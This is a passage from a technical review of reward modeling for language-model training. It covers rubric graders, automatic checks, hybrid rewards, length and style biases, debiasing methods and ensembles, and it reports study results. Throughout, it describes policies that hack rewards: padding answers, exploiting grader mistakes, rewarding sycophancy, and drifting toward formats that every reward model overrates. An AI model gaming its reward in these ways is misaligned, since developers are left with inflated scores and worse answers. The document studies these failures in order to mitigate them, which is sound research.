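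Response B gets 0.66 even though it omits the fact the user most needs, because a weighted sum lets points for minor merits offset a serious omission. Gunjal and colleagues found such fixed sums brittle and got better results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10.

In their most controlled experiment, they trained policies on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench and tested them on 1,000 others. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations for which doctors wrote criteria.

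| Reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no guidance | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9 |

Showing the judge a reference answer improved the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which favors policies trained on them. Rubrics still beat unguided ratings on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, but the relative gain was at most 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

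The choice of grader raises another doubt. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to provide the rewards in training and to grade the policies in their main evaluation. A later study, also from Scale AI, shows why this matters.

### How policies exploit rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, they compared both graders with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On science responses, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%, compared with 5.5% and 2.4% for GPT-OSS-120B.

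At regular points in training, the researchers measured the share of the policy's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science, so by the end most of the new credit was given by mistake. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker grader, peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving to the end.

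The graders made much the same kinds of mistakes, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the response only implied, or accepted statements that were on topic but missed the specific point. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements should prevent many mistakes of the first kind.

A better grader doesn't help with errors the rubric doesn't cover. Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, judges that saw the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges that didn't see it preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The criteria mostly rewarded answers for including particular content, so a longer answer with more claims could meet more of them, and a false claim lowered the score only if a criterion ruled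 it out. The judges without the rubric were also language models, so human experts might weigh the trade-off differently.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without a panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without being shown it. In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. But the training reward kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

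### Automatic checks

Gunjal and colleagues point out that a verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check. The reward is 1 or 0, and persuasive writing doesn't affect it. This kind of reward suits mathematics, code, logic puzzles and instructions such as a word limit.

An automatic check can reject correct answers. Suppose the expected answer is "1/2" and the policy samples four responses: one ends in "1/2", one in "0.5", and two are wrong. A strict text comparison gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO subtracts the average reward of 0.25 from each, so training discourages the "0.5" response as strongly as the wrong ones. If all the correct responses use an unexpected form, every reward is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The same happens when a problem is too hard. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16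 responses will contain no correct answer.

Mathematical software can recognize that 0.5 equals 1/2, but rules can't cover every way of phrasing an answer in history or medicine. A learned verifier, which reads the response and the reference answer, is more flexible. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), policies trained with a learned verifier kept improving as the training data grew, both in mathematics and across many subjects. With rule-based rewards, results fluctuated and eventually got worse. One reason may be that the rules rejected correct answers, but the comparison didn't measure how often this happened. However, the policy can exploit a learned verifier's errors, as it can with other learned reward models.

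Checks can also accept bad work. A program that returns stored answers for the test inputs passes the tests without solving the problem, and a guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. Training a judge to match preference labels is also reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, and the judge can earn that reward by giving a correct verdict for a wrong reason. In *R-Align*, rewarding the 14-billion-parameter judge for its verdicts alone raised its label accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with a wrong reason rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. That share also rose by about nine points on each of the other two benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter judge did not show this pattern clearly.

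Mathematics has the same problem, because invalid steps can lead to a correct final answer, and a check of the answer alone would accept them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work that adds criteria that penalize such steps.

### Combining checks and judges

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a hybrid reward system at ByteDance, presented at the NeurIPS conference. It sends each prompt to one of three sources of reward:

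- Where a program can check the response, for example by running code, the program gives the reward.
- For reasoning tasks with a known solution, a generative reward model compares the response with that solution.
- For other tasks, such as creative writing, the generative model compares the response with the best of several earlier responses, which a Bradley–Terry model has selected.

Test scores rose throughout training on tasks checked by programs. They rose until about step 2,800 on tasks judged against a known solution, while on tasks judged against a selected response they rose until about step 2,100 and then fell. Shen and colleagues conclude that checking by program is the most resistant to reward hacking and comparison with a selected response is the least. But the tasks differed along with the signals, so creative writing may also be harder to improve for other reasons.

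The third signal's weakness showed when the team added five million new prompts and the results did not improve. On about 90% of these prompts, the generative model scored the policy's response above the reference, which was supposed to be the best available. The team read the high-scoring responses and found that many were worse than the reference and contained patterns that inflated the score.

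They responded by keeping only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest rewards and by training on code first, then mathematics, then everything. This raised the larger model's overall score in a human evaluation from 64.4 to 67.6 (the model has about 150 billion parameters). The improvement came from choosing and ordering the prompts, and the study did not compare the hybrid reward with a single reward on the same tasks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* reports more direct support for combining rewards, from a 2026 project that found that verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better together than either did alone.

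The signals also differ in how small a difference between responses they can detect. Shen and colleagues grouped prompts by how much the wording of the policy's responses varied. When the generative model had no known solution to compare against, it gave clearly different scores only to responses that differed a lot. Programs and comparisons with a known solution also separated nearly identical responses, which is necessary when one wrong digit makes a calculation wrong.

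### Choosing a signal for each task

| Task | Suitable reward | What to check before training |
|---|---|---|
| Code with tests, mathematics with a definite answer | Automatic check | Rejected responses for correct answers, accepted ones for shortcuts |
| Factual or scientific questions with a known answer in free wording | Model that compares the response with the answer | Whether it accepts paraphrases and rejects near misses |
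| Expert advice with requirements that can be listed | Rubric with a strong grader | Whether the criteria penalize false or irrelevant claims |
| Conversation, style and creative writing | Scalar model or reasoning judge | Accuracy on the policy's own responses and, for a judge, its reasons |

For conversation and style, the choice between a scalar model and a reasoning judge depends largely on the available data and compute. A small scalar model trained on a large, carefully labeled set of comparisons can match or beat a much larger judge, and it scores a response without generating any text. A capable judge is the better starting point when there are few labels, and developers can change its instructions without collecting new data.

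Using a judge in training can take a lot of computation. J1's pointwise judge writes 300 to 400 tokens per assessment, so scoring 16 responses to one prompt takes roughly 5,600 tokens, and voting over 32 assessments of each response takes about 180,000. Grading the same 16 responses against a ten-criterion rubric, one criterion at a time, takes 160 judgments. Voting added little in the benchmark results, so a developer would usually do better to use that computation for a stronger judge.

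## Length, format and other misleading cues

A reward model trained on carefully labeled data can still give high scores for the wrong reasons. Good answers tend to be longer, tidier and more confidently worded than bad ones, and using any feature that predicts the label lowers the Bradley–Terry loss, even if that feature didn't influence the labeler's choice.

Length is the best-studied case. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that people wrote and ranked. Always choosing the longer response would have been right for 66% of the test pairs, and an ordinary reward model was right for 70.1%. The model ranked 86.8% of pairs correctly when the preferred response was longer, but only 39.3% when it was shorter. The overall accuracy doesn't show this gap because held-out pairs from the same source have the same correlation between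 length and preference, so relying on length improves the score.

Policies also exploit response length as a shortcut. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found on three datasets that RLHF depends to a surprising degree on making responses longer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) identifies paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as further cues. Combining several reward models doesn't remove their reliance on a cue that all of them have learned.

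Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for misleading cues in the data used to train several Skywork reward models. When only one response in a pair used a list, labelers chose that response 65.5% of the time. The researchers then had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one cue at a time (length, lists, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. On average, cue strength correlated positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36) but negatively with people's (−0.12). For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

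Confidence and agreement can also mislead reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average. The researchers also added a user's wrong suggestion to questions whose answers the models had ranked correctly without it. The models then favored the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. This preference encourages the kind of sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

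### How RM-Bench separates substance from style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that varies correctness and style separately. In one example, the correct answer is that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

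The benchmark has 1,327 prompts on chat, safety, mathematics and code. For most of them, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the wrong response, so the reward model can't pick the correct one by recognizing which model wrote it. Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each version of the correct response with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In three "normal" comparisons, the styles match. In three "easy" ones, the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in three "hard" ones, the wrong response does.

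| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (implicit reward) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model did worse than chance when style favored the wrong response. SOLAR has the opposite bias, so a model can have a high hard score without ignoring style. The gap between easy and hard scores is more informative. Skywork-Reward-V2, trained on curated pairs, has a gap of only 10.5 points, which suggests that better data can remove much of the bias without a special training method.

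In RM-Bench, the correct answer always counts as the better one. In the chat section, the concise correct answers average 40 tokens and the formatted wrong ones 489, so a user might reasonably value the longer answer despite its error. RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the performance of PPO-trained policies, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench scores, but the comparison used only four reward models and neither correlation was statistically significant.

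### Training pairs that break the correlation

The most direct remedy is to change the data so that the cue no longer predicts the label. For length, a developer can select pairs so that the longer response is the preferred one in half of them. According to *ODIN*, earlier attempts to fix the training data either lowered accuracy or left much of the correlation with length in place.

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead created new pairs. When neither response contained the cue, they had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one and kept the preference label unchanged. Fine-tuning on these pairs reduced the reward model's average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. The design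 makes such overcorrection likely because the added cue always appears in the losing response, which teaches the reward model to penalize the cue rather than ignore it.

Pairs labeled as ties avoid this. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reuses responses written for other prompts. A response to the actual prompt should beat a borrowed one, however polished, and two borrowed responses should tie. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines such ties with pairs that differ in one real quality. A language model identifies what matters for the question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in that respect. Nobody has to list the misleading cues in advance. The method, Crome, raised average RewardBench accuracy by up to 5.4 points and safety accuracy by up to 13.2, and improved best-of-n selection.

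### Taking length out of the reward

A developer can also subtract a penalty for each token from the reward, without changing the data. Suppose a user asks how to take a medicine, and the policy produces three correct answers, A, B and C. B pads A's content with repetition, while C adds a warning the user needs. The last two columns show the scores after subtracting 0.3 or 0.4 points per 100 tokens.

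| Response | Tokens | Original reward | Penalty 0.3 | Penalty 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brief | 150 | 2.0 | 1.55 | 1.40 |
| B: padded | 400 | 2.6 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| C: brief answer plus warning | 500 | 3.2 | 1.70 | 1.20 |

Without a penalty, the padded answer ranks above the brief one. Either penalty reverses that order, but the larger one also puts the brief answer above the one with the warning. Only penalties between 0.24 and 0.34 give the right order here, and another prompt would need a different range.

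*ODIN* learns the correction while training the reward model. Two output layers share the same network, one for quality and one for length, and the sum of their scores has to predict the labeler's choice. An extra loss term,

|correlation(quality score, length)| − correlation(length score, length)

pushes length information into the second score, which the developer discards before training the policy. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But accuracy on pairs with a shorter preferred response rose only from 39.3% to 45.4%. One possible reason is that the loss measures correlation across many prompts, whereas ranking depends on differences between responses to the same prompt.

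In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found this problem in a published method that estimates the typical reward at each length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average correlation between reward and length across all responses fell from 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute value. But among responses to the same prompt, all four recent reward models ended up favoring shorter ones. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, all five models tested favored longer responses, and best-of-n accuracy with one of them fell by 3.6 points.

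Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal activity instead. They average its final hidden state over long correct answers, subtract the average over short correct answers, and treat the result as the direction that represents length. They then remove the component along this direction before the last layer computes the reward. On AlpacaEval, this cut the average within-prompt correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04. On GSM8K, best-of-n accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The technique also worked for hedging but not for agreement with the user, because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with right ones.

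### Rewarding responses that fit the prompt

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from the prompt instead of a list of cues. In their causal model, every response has two independent sources: the intent behind the prompt, and artifacts such as padding or flattery that could appear in a response to any prompt. If this is right, a response that addresses the prompt should contain enough information to reconstruct it, and artifacts shouldn't help with the reconstruction.

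Their method, CARP, first trains a linear decoder to predict Llama 3 8B's internal representation of a prompt from a response to that prompt. The researchers took 20,000 prompts from two public datasets and collected four responses to each, three of them from large language models. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes another model's internal activity with a few active features, converted each response into a vector with 192 active entries, which the decoder took as input. The four responses share an intent but differ in style, so stylistic features should tend to cancel out. The trained decoder's squared error on a response is that response's alignment score s, and a lower score means a better fit.

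In a test on 300 pairs, the decoder scored the original response above a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. A decoder trained on 80,000 prompts with one response each did so 83.3% of the time, so several responses per prompt helped more than additional prompts. The decoder did no better than chance (48.7%) at distinguishing responses that people had preferred from those they had rejected. The score therefore measures fit to the prompt and can't replace preference labels.

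The second stage adds the score to the reward model's loss, where Δ is again the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one:

loss = −log σ(Δ + k(s_chosen − s_rejected))

When the chosen response fits the prompt better, the added term is negative and training pushes Δ up harder than when it fits worse. In theory, the best reward under this loss is the ordinary reward minus k × s, so the decoder isn't needed after training.

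Lu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 reward models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on 70,000 public preference pairs for two epochs, using the added term only in the second epoch. For the larger model, k was 64,000, which, taken at face value, makes the term act much like a filter. When Δ = 0, the ordinary loss pushes with a strength of 0.5. With the term added, the strength falls to 0.002 if the chosen response's score is worse by 0.0001, and rises to 0.998 if it is better by that amount. Because a safe refusal can look off-topic, the researchers switched the term off when the chosen response's score was worse by more than 0.005, which was about 7% of cases.

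The table shows RewardBench accuracy for the 9-billion-parameter models, including the researchers' own version of RRM.

| Training method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.4 | 63.4 | 89.7 | 82.9 | 83.2 |
| RRM | 97.2 | 68.0 | 81.0 | 91.4 | 85.9 |
| CARP | 94.7 | 68.9 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 86.8 |

CARP gained 3.6 points over ordinary training, mostly in reasoning, but lost some accuracy in ordinary chat and safety. For the 2-billion-parameter models, RRM had a higher weighted average than CARP (75.5 against 74.5). The CARP results are for the best-performing value of k, which slightly favors CARP.

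The improvement in selected answers was smaller. When the 9-billion-parameter reward models chose the best of eight responses, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 40.99% with or without CARP. After a statistical correction for length, CARP raised the win rate from 48.3% to 49.9%. The responses selected with CARP were also about 3% shorter. Lu and colleagues did not train a policy with reinforcement learning.

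*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also separates causes from artifacts, but inside the reward model. The method splits the model's internal representation in two and computes the reward from only one part. It also trains a second predictor to recover the reward from the other part, and removes from that part the information that makes this possible.

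### When length or structure is part of quality

These methods risk discarding useful information, as the answer with the warning showed. CARP assumes that artifacts are independent of intent, which is doubtful for length because a request for a detailed plan calls for a long answer. Training against lists also moved the models away from human judgment in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, because people favored the list versions about as much as the reward models' scores did.

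Reducing length bias usually lowers average accuracy only slightly. ODIN lost 0.9 points, and removing the length direction lowered the average on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. But accuracy can fall more on pairs where length is a useful cue. When the preferred response was longer, ODIN's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4%. Fein and colleagues also found that several recent reward models, whose developers had tried to limit length bias, now penalize length. These models scored a correct mathematical solution above a wrong one less often when the correct one was wordy.

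A fixed correction for length penalizes necessary detail along with padding. *CoLD* (2025) describes a method that separates the length and quality rewards and recombines them according to the query. This would let length count towards the reward for a detailed plan but not for the answer to a yes-or-no question.

### Whether the gains survive policy training

Several corrected reward models have produced better policies. GPT-4 rated policies trained with *ODIN*, using PPO and a similar algorithm, above ordinary policies when their responses were equally long and had at least 210 tokens. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred ODIN's. *RRM* raised the length-controlled win rate of a policy trained with DPO from 33.5% to 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement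 learning with a more robust reward model made answers 40% shorter and raised the win rate by 7%.

These results don't rule out that the policy has started to exploit a different cue. Lamparth and colleagues tested for this by training Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, with and without a length penalty. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens and left accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, unchanged. But accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer, fell from 56% to 41%, while the average confidence it expressed rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, TriviaQA accuracy and confidence stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. A likely reason is that hedging makes answers longer and reward models already penalize it.

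This result comes from one small policy and one reward model, but few other studies have looked for such side effects. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing reward model bias, and none reported enough to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another. They also proved that no score on a fixed set of responses can establish whether a correction will help, even if the score uses each response's true quality. In the proof, the reward model, the correction and the test data stay the same, but the correction can improve or reduce true quality depending on the starting policy. They therefore recommend optimizing against the corrected reward from at least two starting policies, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting responses.

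## Ensembles of reward models

If developers correct a reward model's reliance on one misleading cue, the policy can still exploit another. An ensemble can reduce this exploitation without developers having to identify each cue. Several reward models score every response, and the developer combines their scores into one reward. If one model overrates padded answers and the others don't, padding raises the combined reward less than it would with that model alone. This protection depends on the models making different mistakes.

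### How much averaging can remove

Suppose each of J reward models gives a response its true quality plus an error with variance σ². If the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the error of the average score has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyzes ensembles with the standard formula for the variance of an average of correlated errors. If each model's error has variance σ², averaging five models with independent errors reduces the variance to 0.2σ². With a correlation of 0.5 between errors, five models reduce it only to 0.6σ², and no number of models can bring it below 0.5σ². In general, J models whose errors have correlation ρ reduce the variance as much as J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models would, which is about 1.7 for these five.

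Correlation between the models' errors also affects how much a policy can be optimized against an ensemble. If the errors have no heavier tails than a normal distribution and v is the variance of the average's error, the expected overestimate for the response chosen by best-of-n sampling is at most √(2v log n), apart from any constant offset. With five models and a correlation of 0.5, this limit is 23% lower than for one model. The limit is therefore the same when the ensemble chooses among about 100 responses as when one model chooses among 16.

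Disagreement between the reward models in an ensemble measures only the errors they don't share. If five models each score a response 2.0, its true quality may be 2.0, or it may be 0.5 with all five models overrating it by 1.5. Telling these cases apart requires evidence other than the scores, such as human judgments or an automatic check.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves a similar result for policies trained with a KL penalty. The result holds if the reward models come independently from the same training process and the policy reaches the exact optimum. As the number of reward models n grows, the true quality of a policy trained on their average reward approaches that of a policy trained on the training process's mean reward, and the expected gap shrinks as 1/√n. This limit is the best possible quality if the mean reward is correct,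 but if the mean reward is biased, adding more models only makes the policy fit the biased reward more closely. The paper includes no experiments with ensembles.

### Rules for combining the scores

Developers can combine the scores by taking their mean, median or minimum. They can also apply a variance penalty, which takes the mean and subtracts λ times the variance of the scores, so that responses the models score differently get a lower reward. The table applies these rules to two responses, with λ = 0.5.

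| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from five models | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, −1.0 | 1.1, 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.0 |
| Mean | 1.40 | 1.04 |
| Median | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Minimum | −1.00 | 0.90 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.68 | 1.03 |

A scores higher under the mean and the median, while B scores higher under the minimum and the variance penalty. With λ below about 0.25, A would also score higher under the variance penalty.

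The right choice depends on why the fifth model gives A such a low score. If A recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine and only the fifth model penalizes this, B is the better choice. But if the fifth model gives a low score to any answer that contains a table, the cautious rules reject the better answer.

The rules also differ in how they handle a single faulty model. If one of five models overrates a response by 5 points, the mean rises by 1 point, and the minimum can't rise above the lowest score from the other four. If one model underrates a response by 5 points, the mean falls by 1 point, but the minimum can fall by the full 5. None of the rules reduces an error that all five models share. Adding 1.5 to every score leaves the variance unchanged and raises the result of every rule by 1.5.

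### Putting the models on a common scale

Each Bradley–Terry model's rewards for a given prompt can include an arbitrary constant, so a developer has to account for these constants before combining the models.

Suppose the fifth model gave A 3.0 and B 5.0 instead of −1.0 and 1.0. It still scores B 2 points higher, so its training loss is the same. However, the minimum is now 1.9 for A and 0.9 for B, and the variance-penalized scores are 2.12 and 0.59. Both rules switch from B to A, although each of the five models ranks A and B as it did before. The mean also ranks them as before, because adding 4 to both of the fifth model's scores raises both averages by 0.8.

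In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) fix the constant during training by adding a small penalty to the loss. The penalty is 0.01 times the square of the sum of the two rewards in each pair, and it keeps the rewards centered near zero. If the models are already trained, a developer could instead have each model score several responses to the same prompt and subtract that model's average before combining the scores.

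The models' scores should also have a similar spread, because a model whose scores range over 30 points would otherwise outweigh one whose scores range over 2. Afrin and Shihab standardize each model's scores using separate data. They warn that shifting all of a model's scores by the same amount doesn't remove offsets that differ between prompts.

### Five reward models against a synthetic gold standard

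*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles in the synthetic setup introduced by Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold standard and labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models, which had 44 million parameters each in most experiments. The five were trained on the same data but with different random seeds, which changed the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples.

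The first experiments used the ensembles for best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. The final gold reward exceeded the single-model average by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold reward eventually fell when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking the mean, but not with the minimum or the variance penalty.

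These percentages depend on where zero lies on the reward scale, so win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, the response chosen by an ensemble had a higher gold reward than the one chosen by a single model on about 58% of prompts, whichever rule the ensemble used. For proxies with 1.3 billion parameters, the win rate was 72% with the mean and 74% with the variance penalty.

With an ensemble, the developer also does not need to pick a good seed. Loss on held-out pairs would have been a poor basis for that choice, because the single model with the highest loss did not cause overoptimization, while others with lower losses did.

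The choice of rule mattered more in reinforcement learning. The table shows how often policies trained by PPO with an ensemble and noisy labels beat policies trained with a single model.

| Size of each proxy | Mean | Variance penalty (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

This is probably because PPO moves the policy toward responses that some of the models overrate. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy trained on their mean. With a variance penalty of λ = 0.1, it grew by only about 20%.

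Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum reward across the ensemble or penalizing variance reduced overoptimization under PPO but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented the decline in gold reward without a noticeable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly reduced the final gold reward.

Ensembles of four or five models did about equally well, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse. In a run of 10,000 steps instead of the usual 3,000, the gold reward stayed close to its best level.

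The gold reward can miss factual errors, as the sample answers to one prompt show. The prompt asked for the closest airport to Seattle. The policy trained with a single reward model kept repeating that Seattle-Tacoma International Airport is a major hub. The policies trained with ensembles repeated themselves less but got the airport's location wrong. The one trained with the variance penalty placed it 70 miles east of the city, and the one trained with the minimum gave a distance of 43 miles. The airport is about 14 miles south of Seattle.

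### Models from different pretraining runs

Coste and colleagues' proxies all started from the same pretrained model, so they may have inherited the same weaknesses. To test whether this matters, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The runs at each size differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model with five different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering helpfully in a dialogue, and summarizing news factually. The first two used human preference labels.

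The reward models had similar accuracy on held-out data but often chose different summaries as the best. For the Reddit summaries, the 25 largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. When two of them each chose the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 26% of the time if they didn't.

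Models from the same pretraining run also shared some of their overestimates. The chosen summary got an average reward of 2.88 from the model that selected it, 2.63 from models with the same pretraining, and 2.35 from models with different pretraining. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed can therefore miss errors that models from other pretraining runs would expose.

The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models, varying either the pretraining seed or only the fine-tuning seed. They also tested a rule that subtracts the standard deviation instead of a multiple of the variance. Each reward model had 3 billion parameters and selected from 64 summaries or 32 dialogue responses. The next table shows how often the selected response beat an ordinary response from the starting policy, according to a larger T5 reward model.

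| Rule | Summaries, pretraining seeds | Summaries, fine-tuning seeds | Dialogue, pretraining seeds | Dialogue, fine-tuning seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% | 87.3% | 81.6% | 80.5% |
| Mean − standard deviation | 89.5% | 87.2% | 79.7% | 78.8% |
| Median | 88.9% | 86.7% | 79.8% | 79.0% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 86.8% | 79.2% | 78.8% |
| Single model | 85.3% | 85.3% | 77.9% | 77.9% |

Every ensemble beat the average single model, and varying the pretraining seed always helped more than varying only the fine-tuning seed. The mean did best in all four columns. The cautious rules slightly beat the mean only on summaries with the smaller models, which suggests that small models are more likely to make large individual errors.

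Varying the pretraining seed also made reinforcement learning more robust. The following table shows how the larger T5 model's average reward for Reddit summaries changed when the researchers weakened the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01. The ensembles averaged their members' rewards.

| Reward used in training | 220 million parameters | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
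| Single model | −0.46 → −1.78 | 1.51 → 1.43 | 1.59 → 1.73 |
| Fine-tuning seeds | −0.46 → −1.31 | 1.66 → 1.56 | 2.09 → 2.36 |
| Pretraining seeds | −0.34 → −0.82 | 1.85 → 2.04 | 2.00 → 2.37 |

With 220 million parameters, weakening the penalty made the policy worse even for the ensemble with different pretraining seeds. With 770 million, only that ensemble benefited from the weaker penalty. With 3 billion, both kinds of ensemble did much better than a single model and about equally well, so separate pretraining was not an advantage at every size.

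### Errors that all the models reward

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined how the policies' responses changed during training, to look for problems that these scores might not show. They found five forms of reward hacking that were not prevented by ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds.

In the dialogue task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, whether training used the ensemble or any one of three of its members alone. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the original post. News summaries, which the reward models graded for factual consistency, became shorter and contained fewer numbers, leaving fewer specific claims that could contradict the source.

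In the list example, the training labels did not favor lists. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses had that format, so removing what little correlation there was between lists and preference from the data would not have helped.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves to responses far from the training data, where all the reward models generalize incorrectly in the same direction. Ensembles often estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but can be confidently wrong far from it. A variance penalty gives little protection there, because the models give similar scores.

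Shared errors can also make a reward too low. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, a November 2026 study of language models as judges, a policy can learn to refuse when its judges share such an error, even when the reward comes from a jury of several judges.

### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Both found that ensembles usually beat single models. The two groups differed mainly in where they got their labels and what they counted as a failure.

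The synthetic setup can't reveal an error that the proxies share with the gold model, such as a bias toward long answers. The added label noise was also random, so it didn't favor any particular kind of response. The errors a proxy learns from randomly flipped labels probably depend partly on its seed, and averaging can remove that part. Human labels, however, can contain consistent mistakes, which every model trained on them may learn.

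Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human labels and examined the responses directly, so they could find changes that a reward score would not reveal. They also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on the preference data, to compare the responses. PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking than the larger T5 reward model, which was trained on the same data as the ensembles. An evaluator whose training is similar to the ensembles' can therefore miss some of the same errors.

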